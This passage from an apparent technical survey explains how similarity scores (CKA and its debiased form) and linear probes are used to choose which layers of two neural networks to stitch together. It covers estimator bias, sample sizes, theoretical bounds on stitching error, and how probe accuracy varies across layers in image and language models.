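CKA is invariant to rotations and reflections of the activations. If $U$ is an orthogonal matrix, then $(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XUU^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, so the similarity matrix stays the same. Reordering the units is a special case, so CKA avoids the problem that Lenc and Vedaldi had when they connected networks directly. CKA is also invariant to uniform scaling, because multiplying all of $X$ by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies $K$ by $\alpha^2$, which cancels in the cosine. But CKA is not invariant to linear maps that stretch some directions more than others, such as the one that turns $X$ into $Z$.

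An affine stitching layer can undo any invertible linear map, so it might seem better to use a score that ignores all such maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues against this. Suppose a score $s$ satisfies $s(XA, Y) = s(X, Y)$ for every invertible matrix $A$. Take two layers $X_1$ and $X_2$ with $p$ units each, where $p$ is at least the number of inputs $n$, and suppose that both matrices have rank $n$. We can add $p-n$ rows to each to make invertible square matrices $X_1'$ and $X_2'$. Now set

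$$A = (X_1')^{-1}X_2'$$

Then $X_1'A = X_2'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation say that $X_1A = X_2$. It follows that

$$s(X_1, Y) = s(X_1A, Y) = s(X_2, Y)$$

The score can't distinguish between any two layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, even if one comes from a trained network and the other from a random number generator. Linear probes have a similar problem with wide layers if we score them on their training examples.

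With 10,000 images, the theorem applies to many convolutional layers if each image gets one row containing all its activations, since 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid already make 65,536 columns. It doesn't apply to a layer of 512 units measured on the same images.

The same paper gives a second argument, based on training. Stretching a layer's activations changes how later layers learn, because gradient descent fits high-variance directions first. Rotating the activations has no such effect in the linear case. Networks trained from different starting weights also develop similar large components, and a score that ignores stretching would discard that similarity.

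This second argument is weaker for stitching, because both networks have finished training. If we fit the stitching layer by direct matching, the least-squares solution uses low-variance directions as readily as high-variance ones. But gradient descent may be slow to pick up an important low-variance direction, so a low CKA could still be a sign that a connection will take longer to train.

The $R^2$ of the least-squares fit, which is the share of the receiver layer's variance that the mapped source activations reproduce, measures more directly what a linear map can do. In the example, $R^2$ is 1 from $X$ to $Z$, where CKA is 0.22. From $Y$ to $X$ it is 0.9, because the lost label accounts for only a tenth of the variance in $X$. So $R^2$ avoids CKA's misleadingly low score for $Z$, but it is still high for $Y$ despite the lost label. It also does not change under any invertible linear map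 of the source, so for wide layers it is only meaningful on inputs that we did not use for the fit.

Another possible remedy is to standardise the units before computing CKA. This turns both $X$ and $Z$ into multiples of $[u, v]$, which raises their CKA to 1, and it lowers the CKA of $X$ and $Y$ to about 0.71. But it works only because each unit holds one of the two directions. If we first rotate both $X$ and $Z$ by 45 degrees, all the units have the same variance, so standardising leaves CKA at 0.22.

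### Chance similarity when inputs are few

The formula above tends to overestimate similarity when there are few inputs and many units. In a wide layer, the activation vectors of unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each vector's dot product with itself, which lies on the diagonal of $K$ or $L$, is much larger than its dot product with any other. Both matrices are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, and their cosine is high even if the layers have nothing in common. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace much of the bias to these diagonal entries, whose contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of inputs $n$ grows.

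Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns:

$$\frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\big(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\big)\big(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\big)}}$$

When both layers have $p$ units, this simplifies to $p/(p+n+1)$, which gives the following chance levels:

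| Inputs | 512 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Chance levels for trained layers are usually lower than the formula gives, because their units are correlated and behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The bias can still distort a ranking, since it raises the scores of wide layers more than those of narrow ones. For example, with 1,000 inputs and a source layer of 512 units, the formula gives a score of about 0.26 for an unrelated receiver layer of 256 units and about 0.48 for one of 2,048 units. In a convolutional network whose later layers have more channels, the uncorrected score could favour late layers just because they are wider.

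Murphy and colleagues showed the effect on real data by comparing two image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. When they shuffled the scans so that the scans no longer matched the images, the uncorrected CKA barely fell. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, it didn't fall at all.

### The debiased estimator

The usual correction replaces the plain estimate of HSIC with an unbiased one from *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007). Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the similarity matrices, computed from uncentred activations, with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of $n$ ones. The estimate is

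$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

Zeroing the diagonals removes the comparisons of inputs with themselves, and the last two terms do the work of centring. The debiased CKA is

$$\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)}}$$

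For unrelated layers, the debiased score is close to 0 and can be slightly negative. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it was zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly matched ones. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports the same kind of shuffling test with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, in which the debiased score never exceeded 0.00054.

Some bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Chun and colleagues found that the remaining error was small compared with the other biases they studied.

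Debiasing also makes it possible to work in small batches. Storing the activations of a wide layer for a whole dataset can take too much memory, so Nguyen and colleagues split the inputs into minibatches and average each of the three HSIC terms over them before taking the ratio:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\sum_{b}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{b}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)}\,\sqrt{\sum_{b}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}$$

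Here $K_b$ and $L_b$ are the similarity matrices for batch $b$, and the averaging factors cancel. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times. The plain estimator would not work here, because averaging over more batches doesn't remove the bias within each batch. For two unrelated layers of 512 independent units, it would stay near 0.67 with any number of batches. *Objectives Matter* (2023), a study of vision transformers, used the unbiased estimator and found no noticeable difference between batch sizes from 32 to 1,024.

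A different bias appears if we keep only some of a layer's units to save memory, as Alain and Bengio did for their probes. Chun and colleagues show that the debiased score is then too low on average. The size of the error depends on the layer's effective dimension, $\gamma = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which is the number of components that share the variance if they share it equally. If we keep $m$ units from each of two layers with the same $\gamma$, and all units have equal variance, we measure roughly

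$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{1+(\gamma-1)/m}$$

With $\gamma = 200$ and $m = 200$, two perfectly matching layers would score about 0.5. The error is larger for layers with a higher effective dimension, so it can change a ranking. Keeping all the units avoids this error.

Papers don't always report which variant of CKA they used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) ran several variants on the same data and got different values, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

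### How many inputs are enough

Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. *Objectives Matter* used 1,024 images per comparison and reported no noticeable change with up to a million. Both results are for particular image models, and the second used the debiased estimator. With the plain estimator, wider layers need more inputs. To keep the CKA that layers of independent units would get by chance below 0.05, about 10,000 inputs are needed at 512 units and about 78,000 at 4,096.

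Theory suggests that complicated inputs don't require more samples. Xiong and colleagues studied a close relative of CKA, the centred kernel distance, which measures the difference between two similarity structures without normalising them. They treat both the inputs and the units as random samples. With $\mathrm{CKD}$ as the true distance and $\epsilon = 1/n + 1/p_1 + 1/p_2$, the variance of their estimate of $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ is at most a constant times

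$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$$

The dimension of the input space doesn't appear in this rate. Xiong and colleagues do not analyze CKA as completely. Their advice to sample about as many inputs as units is meant mainly for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. Someone choosing layers in an artificial network can record every unit, so they only need to worry about the number of inputs.

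Searching over many pairs of layers inflates the best CKA score, just as searching over layers inflates the best probe score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a shuffling test that accounts for this. The test shuffles the order of the inputs for one network, recomputes the score for every pair of layers and records the maximum. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance. If $m$ of $N$ shuffles give a maximum at least as high as the original, the p-value is $(m+1)/(N+1)$.

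Earlier studies reported that larger models have more similar representations by measures such as CKA, but Gröger and colleagues found that this trend largely disappeared once they corrected for width and the number of layer pairs. For choosing which layers to connect, the test can show that the best pair is more similar than chance, but not that it is more similar than the second-best pair. Recomputing the scores on several random samples of inputs would show whether the ranking of the pairs is stable.

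### Choosing the inputs

CKA depends on the inputs used to compare the layers, and a different set can reverse a ranking. In the four-input example, suppose inputs 1 and 2 appear 49 times each and inputs 3 and 4 once each. The first unit of $X$ now hardly varies, because it has the same value in 98 of the 100 rows. After centring, CKA falls from 0.994 to 0.58 for $X$ and $Y$ and rises from 0.22 to 0.82 for $X$ and $Z$, so $Z$ is now the better match for $X$ even though the layers haven't changed.

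Ciernik and colleagues measured how much similarity scores depend on the dataset by comparing 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Scores were stable for pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity and varied most for pairs in between. They also varied more for supervised classifiers than for many models trained without labels. The researchers compared whole models, mostly using a late layer of each, but someone choosing between several moderately similar layers may face the same instability. As with probes, the inputs should come from the task the stitched network will perform.

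For transformers, we also have to decide what counts as a row. There are three common choices:

- **Every token:** *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* used 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences, and *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) used all tokens except padding.
- **One token per text:** *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used the last token of the input.
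- **The average over tokens:** *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) averaged the activations in the final layer.

Computing CKA on every token most closely matches the input a stitching layer processes. But tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so 75,804 rows contain less information than 75,804 separate texts would. The debiased estimator removes comparisons of a token with itself, but not comparisons between neighbouring tokens.

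Averaging activations over tokens can also distort the comparison. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaged activations from language models had a cosine similarity of about 1 for almost any two words, because one token near the start had enormous activations whatever the text. Centring removes that token's contribution if it is the same for every text. In an average, however, the contribution shrinks as the number of tokens grows, so texts could appear different just because their lengths differ. Excluding the first token, as that study did, is a simple precaution.

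Very large activations can also affect comparisons that keep tokens separate. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared English sentences with their French translations in Mistral-7B, matching tokens by position, and got an average CKA of 0.9997. One token with extreme activations at the start of each sentence would be enough to produce such a score, because it would dominate the first principal component for both languages. Scores this close to 1 are of little use for ranking layers.

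### When centring leaves nothing

CKA is undefined if a layer has the same activations for every input. Centring subtracts each column's average, which in this case leaves a matrix of zeros, and the formula becomes 0/0.

In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) wanted to fine-tune only the layers of RoBERTa that change their input most. RoBERTa is a language model that places a special classification token at the start of every text. Using only that token's activations, they ranked layers by 1 minus the CKA between each layer's input and output. Before the first layer, the token has no information from the rest of the text, so its activations are identical for all inputs. Their code returned a similarity near 0, which made the first layer look most important. They excluded that layer from the ranking, and including it changed average results by less than 0.2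 percentage points.

Someone looking for layers to connect could make the opposite mistake and reject a usable layer because its CKA is near 0. Using the other tokens as rows as well fixes this, since they do differ between texts. Checking the total variance of each centred matrix before computing any scores is enough to detect the problem.

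## What the mathematics guarantees about a good score

Neither CKA nor a probe uses the receiver's later layers, so any guarantee about the stitched network has to rest on an assumption about them. The closest thing to such a guarantee is a theorem about the error of direct matching, a quantity related to CKA but distinct from it.

### A bound on the stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, study stitching with squared error as the loss. Let $y$ be the correct output for input $x$. The receiver's risk and the stitching error are

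$$R_g = \mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)-y\rVert^2, \qquad R_{\text{stitch}} = \min_{T}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x)))-y\rVert^2$$

where $T$ can be any linear map. The excess stitching risk is $R_{\text{stitch}} - R_g$, the extra error from using the source's activations instead of the receiver's own. It is negative if the stitched network beats the receiver.

Let $\Delta$ be the mean squared error that remains after direct matching:

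$$\Delta = \min_{T}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert^2$$

The theorem assumes that the receiver's later layers are Lipschitz with some constant $\kappa$, which means that moving their input by a distance $d$ moves their output by at most $\kappa d$. Then

$$R_{\text{stitch}} \;\le\; R_g + \kappa^2\Delta + 2\kappa\sqrt{\Delta R_g} \;=\; \big(\sqrt{R_g} + \kappa\sqrt{\Delta}\big)^2$$

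In words, the root-mean-square error of the stitched network exceeds the receiver's by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\Delta}$.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take the map $T$ that direct matching finds. Split the stitched network's error into the difference between its output and the receiver's output, and the receiver's own error.
2. Square the sum and take the average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the cross term to twice the product of the two root-mean-square sizes.
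3. The Lipschitz assumption limits the mean squared difference between the two outputs to $\kappa^2\Delta$.
4. Task loss matching searches over all linear maps, including this one, so its best result can't be worse.

Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound by kernel alignment, but $\Delta$ is the residual of a regression and not a CKA score. If $V$ is the total variance of the receiver layer, then $\Delta = (1-R^2)V$ for centred activations. In terms of the principal components used above to explain CKA,

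$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \mu_j\,(q_i^{\top}r_j)^2}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

CKA also multiplies each term by the source variance $\lambda_i$, but the bound doesn't, because a linear map can amplify a small source component as much as necessary.

The theorem also holds for richer families of maps, as long as $\Delta$ is the smallest error within the family. It does not cover classification accuracy, which can jump when an activation crosses a decision boundary. The argument extends to cross-entropy, because moving the receiver's pre-softmax scores by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $\sqrt2\,d$. The average loss therefore rises by at most $\sqrt2\,\kappa\sqrt{\Delta}$, where $\kappa$ now describes the layers up to those scores.

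### Why the bound rarely ranks pairs

Suppose a receiver sorts images into ten classes with a risk of 0.09, the chosen layer has a total variance of 100, and $\kappa = 1$. A direct match with $R^2 = 0.99$ leaves $\Delta = 1$, so the bound on the stitching error is $(0.3+1)^2 = 1.69$. Assigning a probability of 0.1 to every class for every image has a risk of only 0.9, and the bound falls below that only if $R^2$ is above about 0.996.

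The constant $\kappa$ also depends on the receiver layer. It has to be large enough for the direction to which all the later layers together are most sensitive, even if the leftover error never points that way. An early receiver layer with a small $\Delta$ can therefore have a worse bound than a late one with a larger $\Delta$. Even with exact values of $\kappa$, a pair with a smaller upper bound may perform worse.

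Ranking would require lower bounds as well. Insulla and colleagues prove one for cases where the source's later layers can compute anything that the stitching layer and the receiver's later layers compute together. This can happen when an early source layer feeds a late receiver layer. The stitched network then can't have a lower risk than the best network with the source's architecture. This bound is the same for every receiver layer, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

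Similarity between the two networks doesn't matter when the connection feeds only the receiver's final linear layer, with weights $W_g$. Suppose $W$ holds the weights of the best linear readout of the source layer. If the columns of $W_g$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many receiver units as outputs, then $MW_g = W$ has a solution $M$. With $M$ as the connection, the stitched network computes exactly that readout. Insulla and colleagues conclude that the stitched network's risk equals the source's own, so a good result at the last layer is evidence about the source, not about how well the two networks match.

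### Why stitching has a direction

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, analyse stitching with cross-entropy. Usable information is the amount by which a limited set of predictors can reduce their loss by using a representation. Here the predictors are the receiver's later layers, applied either to the receiver's own activations or to mapped source activations. The usable information about the label that the receiver layer adds to the source layer is

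$$\max\Big(0,\;\min_{T}\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{stitch}}(T) - \mathrm{CE}_{g}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the average cross-entropy. A value of zero means that the stitched network does at least as well as the receiver. Swapping the two networks changes the later layers, the map and the baseline, so the two directions can give different values. The formula is exact, but evaluating it requires training the stitching layer, so it doesn't save any work.

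A connection can work in only one direction because one layer has lost information that the other keeps. In the four-input example, a linear map turns $X$ into $Y$ exactly, but no linear map turns $Y$ into $X$, and CKA is 0.994 in both directions.

A weak stitching layer can also cause the asymmetry. Almudévar and Ortega use the input and output of a single layer as an example, and expect the reverse connection to fail because the layer discards information. That loss prevents the connection from reconstructing the layer's input, but doesn't necessarily prevent the network from predicting labels. A flexible enough map could replace each output with an input that produces it, and the layer would then reproduce the original output. An affine map often can't do this.

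Perfect stitching doesn't show that the source layer contains all the receiver layer's information about the label, although Almudévar and Ortega also claim that it does when the receiver is optimal and the maps are unrestricted. Suppose two layers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Either layer can replace the other without changing the loss, but the two together are more informative than one, because when they agree they are right about 98.8% of the time. A relative accuracy of 1 is therefore possible even when the two networks make mistakes on different inputs.

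To measure the asymmetry, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models with 14 architectures. For each pair, they trained a stitching layer in each direction and subtracted one relative accuracy from the other. The differences clustered around zero, which they attribute to neighbouring layers being nearly identical, but the distribution had heavy tails. They stitched fully connected networks only to each other and convolutional networks only to each other, and did not test transformers.

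One recommendation is to score a pair of layers by the worse of its two directions. This makes sense for deciding whether two layers are equivalent, but someone building a stitched network only needs one direction to work.

### Similarity depends on the maps allowed

Almudévar and Ortega measure how similar one layer is to another by the best $R^2$ that a chosen family of maps can achieve. If every map in family $\mathcal V$ also belongs to family $\mathcal W$, then

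$$R^2_{\mathcal V} \le R^2_{\mathcal W}$$

because searching a larger set can't make the best fit worse. For $X$ and $Z$ in the four-input example, $R^2$ is 0.2 with rotations and reflections, 0.36 with uniform scaling as well, and 1 with any linear map.

CKA closely tracks similarity under the middle family, which allows rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Across pairs of layers from fully connected networks, a fit between the two had an $R^2$ of 0.937. This correlation is empirical and not a theorem, but it suggests that CKA estimates how well a much more restricted map than the usual stitching layer would work.

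Theory can sometimes guarantee a good affine map without any measurement. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) considers two networks with similar layered structures that solve a sufficiently hard task with no redundant units. It proves that if an affine map matches the networks exactly at the last layer, affine maps also match them at every earlier layer. For such networks, the relative-depth rule would be enough to find a match. Ordinary trained networks usually have redundant units, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to them, but the paper also proves approximate versions.

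### CKA as average agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA to the kind of prediction that a probe makes. Let $z$ be a labelling, a list of $n$ numbers with one for each input. For a centred activation matrix $X$, choose the weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac1n z^{\top}Xw - \frac b2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

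The first term rewards predictions that align with the labels, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = X^{\top}z/(bn)$, so the predictions $Xw$ are proportional to $Kz$, where $K = XX^{\top}$. The other layer's predictions are proportional to $Lz$. Up to a constant, the dot product of the two sets of predictions is $z^{\top}KLz$.

Now draw the labelling at random so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}] = I$, for example by tossing a coin for each input and assigning $+1$ or $-1$. The average agreement is

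$$\mathbb{E}[z^{\top}KLz] = \mathrm{tr}(KL) = \sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the typical size of each layer's predictions gives the whole score:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Kz, Lz\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert Kz\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Lz\rVert^2}}$$

A high CKA therefore means that simple linear readouts from the two layers agree on average over random labellings.

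These readouts are weaker than trained probes. Each weight is proportional to its unit's covariance with the label, as it would be after one step of gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero weights. The readout multiplies the part of the labelling along component $i$ by a number proportional to the variance $\lambda_i$. A ridge regression probe, which minimises squared error plus a weight penalty, multiplies it by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+c)$, where $c$ is the penalty strength. If $c$ is small, this factor is close to 1 even for components with fairly small variance, so the probe can read information that hardly affects CKA.

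### One labelling among many

Someone connecting two classifiers cares about one particular labelling, not the average over random ones. To see how little the average may say about it, suppose a yes-or-no label corresponds exactly to component $k$ of a layer, and delete that component. The CKA between the original layer and the altered one is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

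If a layer has 50 equally large components and the altered copy lacks only the one that carries the label, linear CKA between the two is about 0.99. The label can't be linearly decoded from the altered layer, but the readouts still agree on the other 49 components.

Harvey and colleagues also consider the highest and lowest agreement over all labellings of length 1, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(KL+LK)$. The worst case can never guarantee positive agreement, because a labelling that is the same for every input always gives zero agreement after centring.

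A more useful score would put the real labels into $z^{\top}KLz$ and normalise by the lengths of $Kz$ and $Lz$. Besides the labels, this requires only the similarity matrices CKA already uses. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing layers on fixed sets of labels, but they leave this to future work, along with extending their theory from regression to classifiers.

To get a guarantee that covers every labelling, *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two layers as the largest root-mean-square disagreement between their ridge regression probes, over all labellings up to a fixed size. The formula used to compute it instead adds up the squared disagreements over a complete set of perpendicular labellings, and Harvey and colleagues derive the same quantity as an average. The sum is at least as large as any single term, so a small value still guarantees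 that the two probes make similar predictions for the labelling of interest. This guarantee applies only to probes trained separately on each layer, not to what the receiver's later layers do.

### What follows from a high CKA

A CKA of exactly 1 means that two representations have the same similarity structure. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) shows that a linear map exists between any two such representations. The stitching layer can then reproduce the receiver's activations on the measured inputs, and the later layers will behave as usual.

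Below 1, the guarantee weakens quickly. Let the receiver layer have $p$ units and effective dimension $\gamma$, the measure of how evenly its components share the variance. Then

$$1-R^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{\gamma}\,\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}^2\big)}$$

To derive this, we scale $L$ to Frobenius norm 1. Only the part of $L$ that a linear map from the source can reach contributes to CKA, so that part has norm at least CKA. The unreachable part therefore has norm at most $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}^2}$, and its trace is at most $\sqrt p$ times that. Dividing by the trace of the scaled $L$, which is $\sqrt\gamma$, gives the result.

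For a layer with 512 units and an effective dimension of 50, a CKA of 0.95 guarantees essentially nothing about $R^2$. A CKA of 0.99 guarantees an $R^2$ of at least 0.55, and 0.999 guarantees at least 0.86. Real pairs of layers may have an $R^2$ well above these minimums. Even with a high $R^2$, the connected network works only if its later layers are insensitive to the remaining error.

Inferring that the receiver layer also encodes the label requires an assumption about variance. Suppose again that the label corresponds to component $k$ of the source layer. If no unit in the receiver layer is correlated with the label, the CKA can't exceed $\sqrt{1-\lambda_k^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. A higher score therefore proves that at least one unit is correlated with the label, though the correlation may be weak. This threshold is about 0.71 if $\lambda_k^2$ makes up half of the sum, and about 0.99 if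 there are 50 equal components.

### What follows from a low CKA

A low CKA doesn't rule out a connection, as $X$ and $Z$ in the four-input example showed. Replacing the factor of 3 in that example with $t$ keeps the linear map between the two layers exact but changes their CKA to $2t^2/(t^4+1)$, which is only 0.02 at $t = 10$. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that CKA is also sensitive to local shifts of the activations that leave the classes linearly separable.

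A score of exactly 0 rules out direct matching, because the best linear map then explains none of the receiver's variance. Rejecting a pair for a low but positive score requires a further assumption, for example that the stitching layer can only rotate and uniformly scale the activations.

### What follows from accurate probes in both layers

If the receiver's remaining part is just its final linear layer, and $W_g$ meets the conditions given above, the stitching layer can make the network reproduce the probe on the source layer. The best stitched network is therefore at least as accurate as that probe. Neither the receiver's probe nor CKA strengthens this guarantee.

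When nonlinear layers follow the connection, accurate probes on both sides do not guarantee that an affine map can connect the two networks successfully. Suppose each layer has a single unit whose sign is the label. The source unit takes the values ±1 and ±10, and the receiver unit takes only the values ±1. The receiver's later layers answer correctly if the absolute value of their input is between 0.5 and 2, and incorrectly otherwise. Both probes are perfect, but no affine map works. The map must send 1 to at least 0.5 and −1 to at most −0.5, so it has to multiply the source values by at least 0.5. It then sends 1 and 10 to values at least 4.5 apart, which is too far for both to fall between 0.5 and 2.

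A fully collapsed source layer avoids this problem if its class averages are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. An affine map can then send each average to an activation vector that the receiver's later layers classify correctly, provided that such a vector exists for every class.

The probe's labels also have to be at least as detailed as those of the final task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two layers contain the same information about a detailed label, they also contain the same information about any coarser label derived from it. But layers with the same information about the coarser label can still differ in their information about the detailed one.

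## Probe curves and CKA maps of trained models

Probing and CKA can single out a pair of layers only if the scores differ clearly between layers, and in many trained networks they don't. Probe accuracy may rise all the way to the last layer or level off well before it, and CKA can be nearly the same across many consecutive layers.

### A steady rise in image classifiers

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* gives the classic example. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 on the input image and after each of its 16 blocks, using the 1,000 classes that the network had learned to recognise. The probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block:

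| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error rose only once, by one point at block 8. Inception v3 showed a similarly smooth improvement. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because training pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

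On a curve like this, the last layer always has the best probe score, so choosing the layer by best score leaves little computation for the receiver. A lower threshold would allow earlier layers, but the curve has no obvious point at which to set it.

### A broad peak in transformers

In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. A layer's output usually means the residual stream just after that layer's block.

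In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 9 language models. On 24 text classification tasks, probes worked best around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and 50% of the way through the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

However, the peak in the residual stream was shallow. Moving the probe from the final layer to 60% depth changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, depending on the model. Probing the normalised copy of the residual stream that enters the block's feedforward part, at the same depth, gave larger gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points. Odonnat and colleagues chose this location after seeing the results for the same models, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on other models. Scaling may also explain part of the gains, because these probes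 had a weight penalty and normalisation changes the relative sizes of the units.

This finding is only partly useful for connecting two networks. The source can supply activations from any point inside a block. But if we replace only the normalised vector in the receiver, the residual stream still bypasses it, and we still need the receiver's earlier layers to compute that stream. To skip those layers, we have to replace the residual stream itself.

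For the vision transformers, the best place to probe was most often in the final layer. Earlier layers did better when the images were unlike those seen in training, such as the line drawings in the Quickdraw dataset. The best layer was also earlier when Odonnat and colleagues corrupted the test images more severely.

They also probed one vision transformer before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets. Before fine-tuning, middle layers gave the highest probe accuracy on the datasets least like the original training images. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer on all four. This helps explain the steady rise Alain and Bengio saw, since they probed for the same classes the network had learned. If the stitched network has a different task from the source network, an intermediate layer may well have the best probe score.

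*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 text models on 13 datasets and found that the peak also depends on how the probe combines the tokens. When the probe averaged over tokens, 61% of the curves peaked in the first third of the network. When it used only the special classification token, 67% peaked in the last third. Averaging was used only on classification tasks, which could account for some of the difference. But even among classification tasks, the paper's counts imply that only 23% of the curves made without averaging peaked in the first third. A stitching layer receives all the tokens, so neither peak necessarily shows where a connection would work best.

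### Finding the peak without labels

Training a probe at every layer requires labels. Batra and colleagues propose a score that needs only the activations. It is the sum of four terms:

- how far the layer's singular values depart from a power law
- how many directions the activations spread across
- how numerically stable the layer is, including how widely nearby points spread
- a weak preference for layers about 80% of the way through the network

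Across 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset, pooling method and probe type, the best layer beat the last layer by 3.00 points on average, and the layer chosen by the score beat the last layer by 1.20. The chosen layer was among the three best 51.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the last layer and an expected 25% for a layer picked at random from 12.

The formula has no fitted coefficients, but Batra and colleagues compared variants of it on the same 383 combinations, so its form may suit those data. In a smaller test on four larger models, choosing a layer by the score still beat using the last layer, by 0.89 to 5.11 points. For the original group of decoder models, which generate text from left to right, the average gain was only 0.11 points.

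The exact peak is hard to find partly because several layers can be almost equally good. In decoders answering multiple-choice questions, the best layer was in the first third of the network only 46% of the time, but in every case some layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best.

### When every layer scores well

A probe can't help to choose a layer if the label is easy to read at every layer. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) probed three code models to predict which of 11 programming languages a piece of code was written in. Scores were near the maximum at almost every layer, unsurprisingly, since keywords and punctuation often reveal the language. Diera and colleagues therefore considered this probe less informative for choosing a layer.

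They also trained probes to predict topic tags for the problem that the code solved. In the two decoder models, probe performance peaked at 50–60% of the depth and then gradually declined. In the third model, an encoder, the curve was flatter and peaked later. A harder label can therefore reveal differences between layers that an easy one hides, but these differences help in choosing layers only if the stitched network needs the kind of information the label captures.

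In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared probes and CKA on the same activations. They ran language models with and without a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's question. For each layer, they subtracted the activations without the prompt from those with it, and trained a probe on the difference to tell which of five categories the prompt belonged to, such as safety rules or a persona.

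Across 14 models, the probes averaged 97.8% accuracy and never fell below 85% at any layer, compared with 21% for chance. Linear CKA between the prompted and unprompted activations ranged from 0.88 to 1.0. The probe accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the data contained only 19 prompts, each paired with 100 questions. If the same prompts appeared in training and test data, a probe could have learned to recognise individual prompts rather than categories.

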